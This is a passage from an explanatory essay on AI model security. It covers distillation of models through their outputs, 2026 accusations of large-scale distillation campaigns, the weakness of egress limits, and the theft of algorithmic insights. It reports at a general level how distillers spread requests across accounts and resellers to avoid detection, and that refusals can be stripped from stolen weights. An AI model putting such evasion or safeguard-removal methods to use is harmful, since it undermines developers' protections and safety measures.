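Film pirates don't always need a key, because they can record the light from a screen with a camera and the sound from a loudspeaker with a microphone. This is called the analogue hole because the signal at that point was traditionally analogue. HDCP extended protection closer to the viewer but could not extend it beyond the screen. The recording loses some quality, but anyone can then copy it without further loss.

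For an AI model, the counterpart is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone sends many prompts to the original model, the teacher, and collects its answers, then trains a second model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also learns to handle new ones. The teacher's weights stay on the developer's servers throughout.

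Distillation is often legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models. Academics use the technique too. Developers object when rivals distil their models without permission and hide who they are. In February 2026, according to Fox News, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

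The American government has since made broader accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that groups, most of them Chinese, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the warning named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that these companies had exchanged billions of tokens with American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

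According to the warning, Moonshot AI used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, the most advanced model Anthropic sold at the time. The companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies said that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged this but did not direct it.

These accusations come from competitors and from a government that treats Chinese AI as a threat. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of a student model's ability came from its teacher, and the accused companies also do original research. CyberScoop points out that American developers themselves face lawsuits over training on other people's work. Still, the scale of the alleged traffic suggests that the accused companies found the answers worth collecting.

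Egress limits offer little protection here. A billion tokens take up at most about 2 gigabytes, so a hundred billion would take up only about 200 gigabytes. The tokens also leave as ordinary answers to ordinary accounts, which the limits have to allow. Better compression may even help the person copying, since Rinberg and colleagues warn that their methods let someone with access to a model extract more information per bit.

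Distillation copies a model much less completely than a camera copies a film, because the answers collected cover only what somebody thought to ask about. The student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and how much it can learn depends on its own size and earlier training. Training the student also takes chips and engineers, whereas a thief with the weights can start using them immediately. Kratsios's memo described models built by distillation as resting on "fragile foundations".

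Anthropic argues that models distilled on a large scale are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But if the original model reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a distilled model can't learn this directly from its answers. Someone with the stolen weights could remove the refusals and use whatever knowledge the model contains. This is a strong reason to protect weights even if rivals can copy most of a model's commercial abilities through its answers. Just Security also warns that abilities copied through distillation could reach the Chinese military.

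A developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or showing customers less of a model's reasoning, as Anthropic has begun to do, but it can prevent distillation completely only by not selling access to the model. Outsiders can't distil a model that a developer uses only inside the company, so the few ways to obtain its abilities early include stealing the weights and learning how the developer built it.

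### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's study of this problem in July 2026. They use "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others are very short, and they note that even some of the most important lack a natural "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, which someone could reveal in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

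An egress limit does not stop people from leaking ideas. The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, and the experts consulted for it considered human spying highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the strongest states. Employees can also reveal ideas by accident, such as in a conference talk. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a complete method. At the highest level of security, this might involve travel restrictions and on-site housing, which would be hard to impose on researchers who need to combine ideas from different teams.

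Insights vary more than weights in how long they stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks, while others might for years. It depends on how soon a better technique replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. While the advantage lasts, it applies to every model the thief trains, whereas a stolen weight file contains only one model. A method that halves the computing power needed for training would save $50 million on a $100 million model and half the cost of the next one.

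The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later model more useful. A thief without the resources to train models might gain more from stealing the weights, or might sell the method to someone better equipped.

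DeepSeek shows how far good methods can make up for fewer chips. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several benchmarks. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The low cost of the final run is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend developing the same methods, but it suggests how much a newcomer could save by stealing them.

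Protecting a model's weights also helps protect the insights behind it, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to build the model. A developer that loses its weights may therefore lose part of its advantage in later models too. But a developer could keep every copy of its weights behind a strict egress limit and still lose its lead if a few researchers described their work to a rival.
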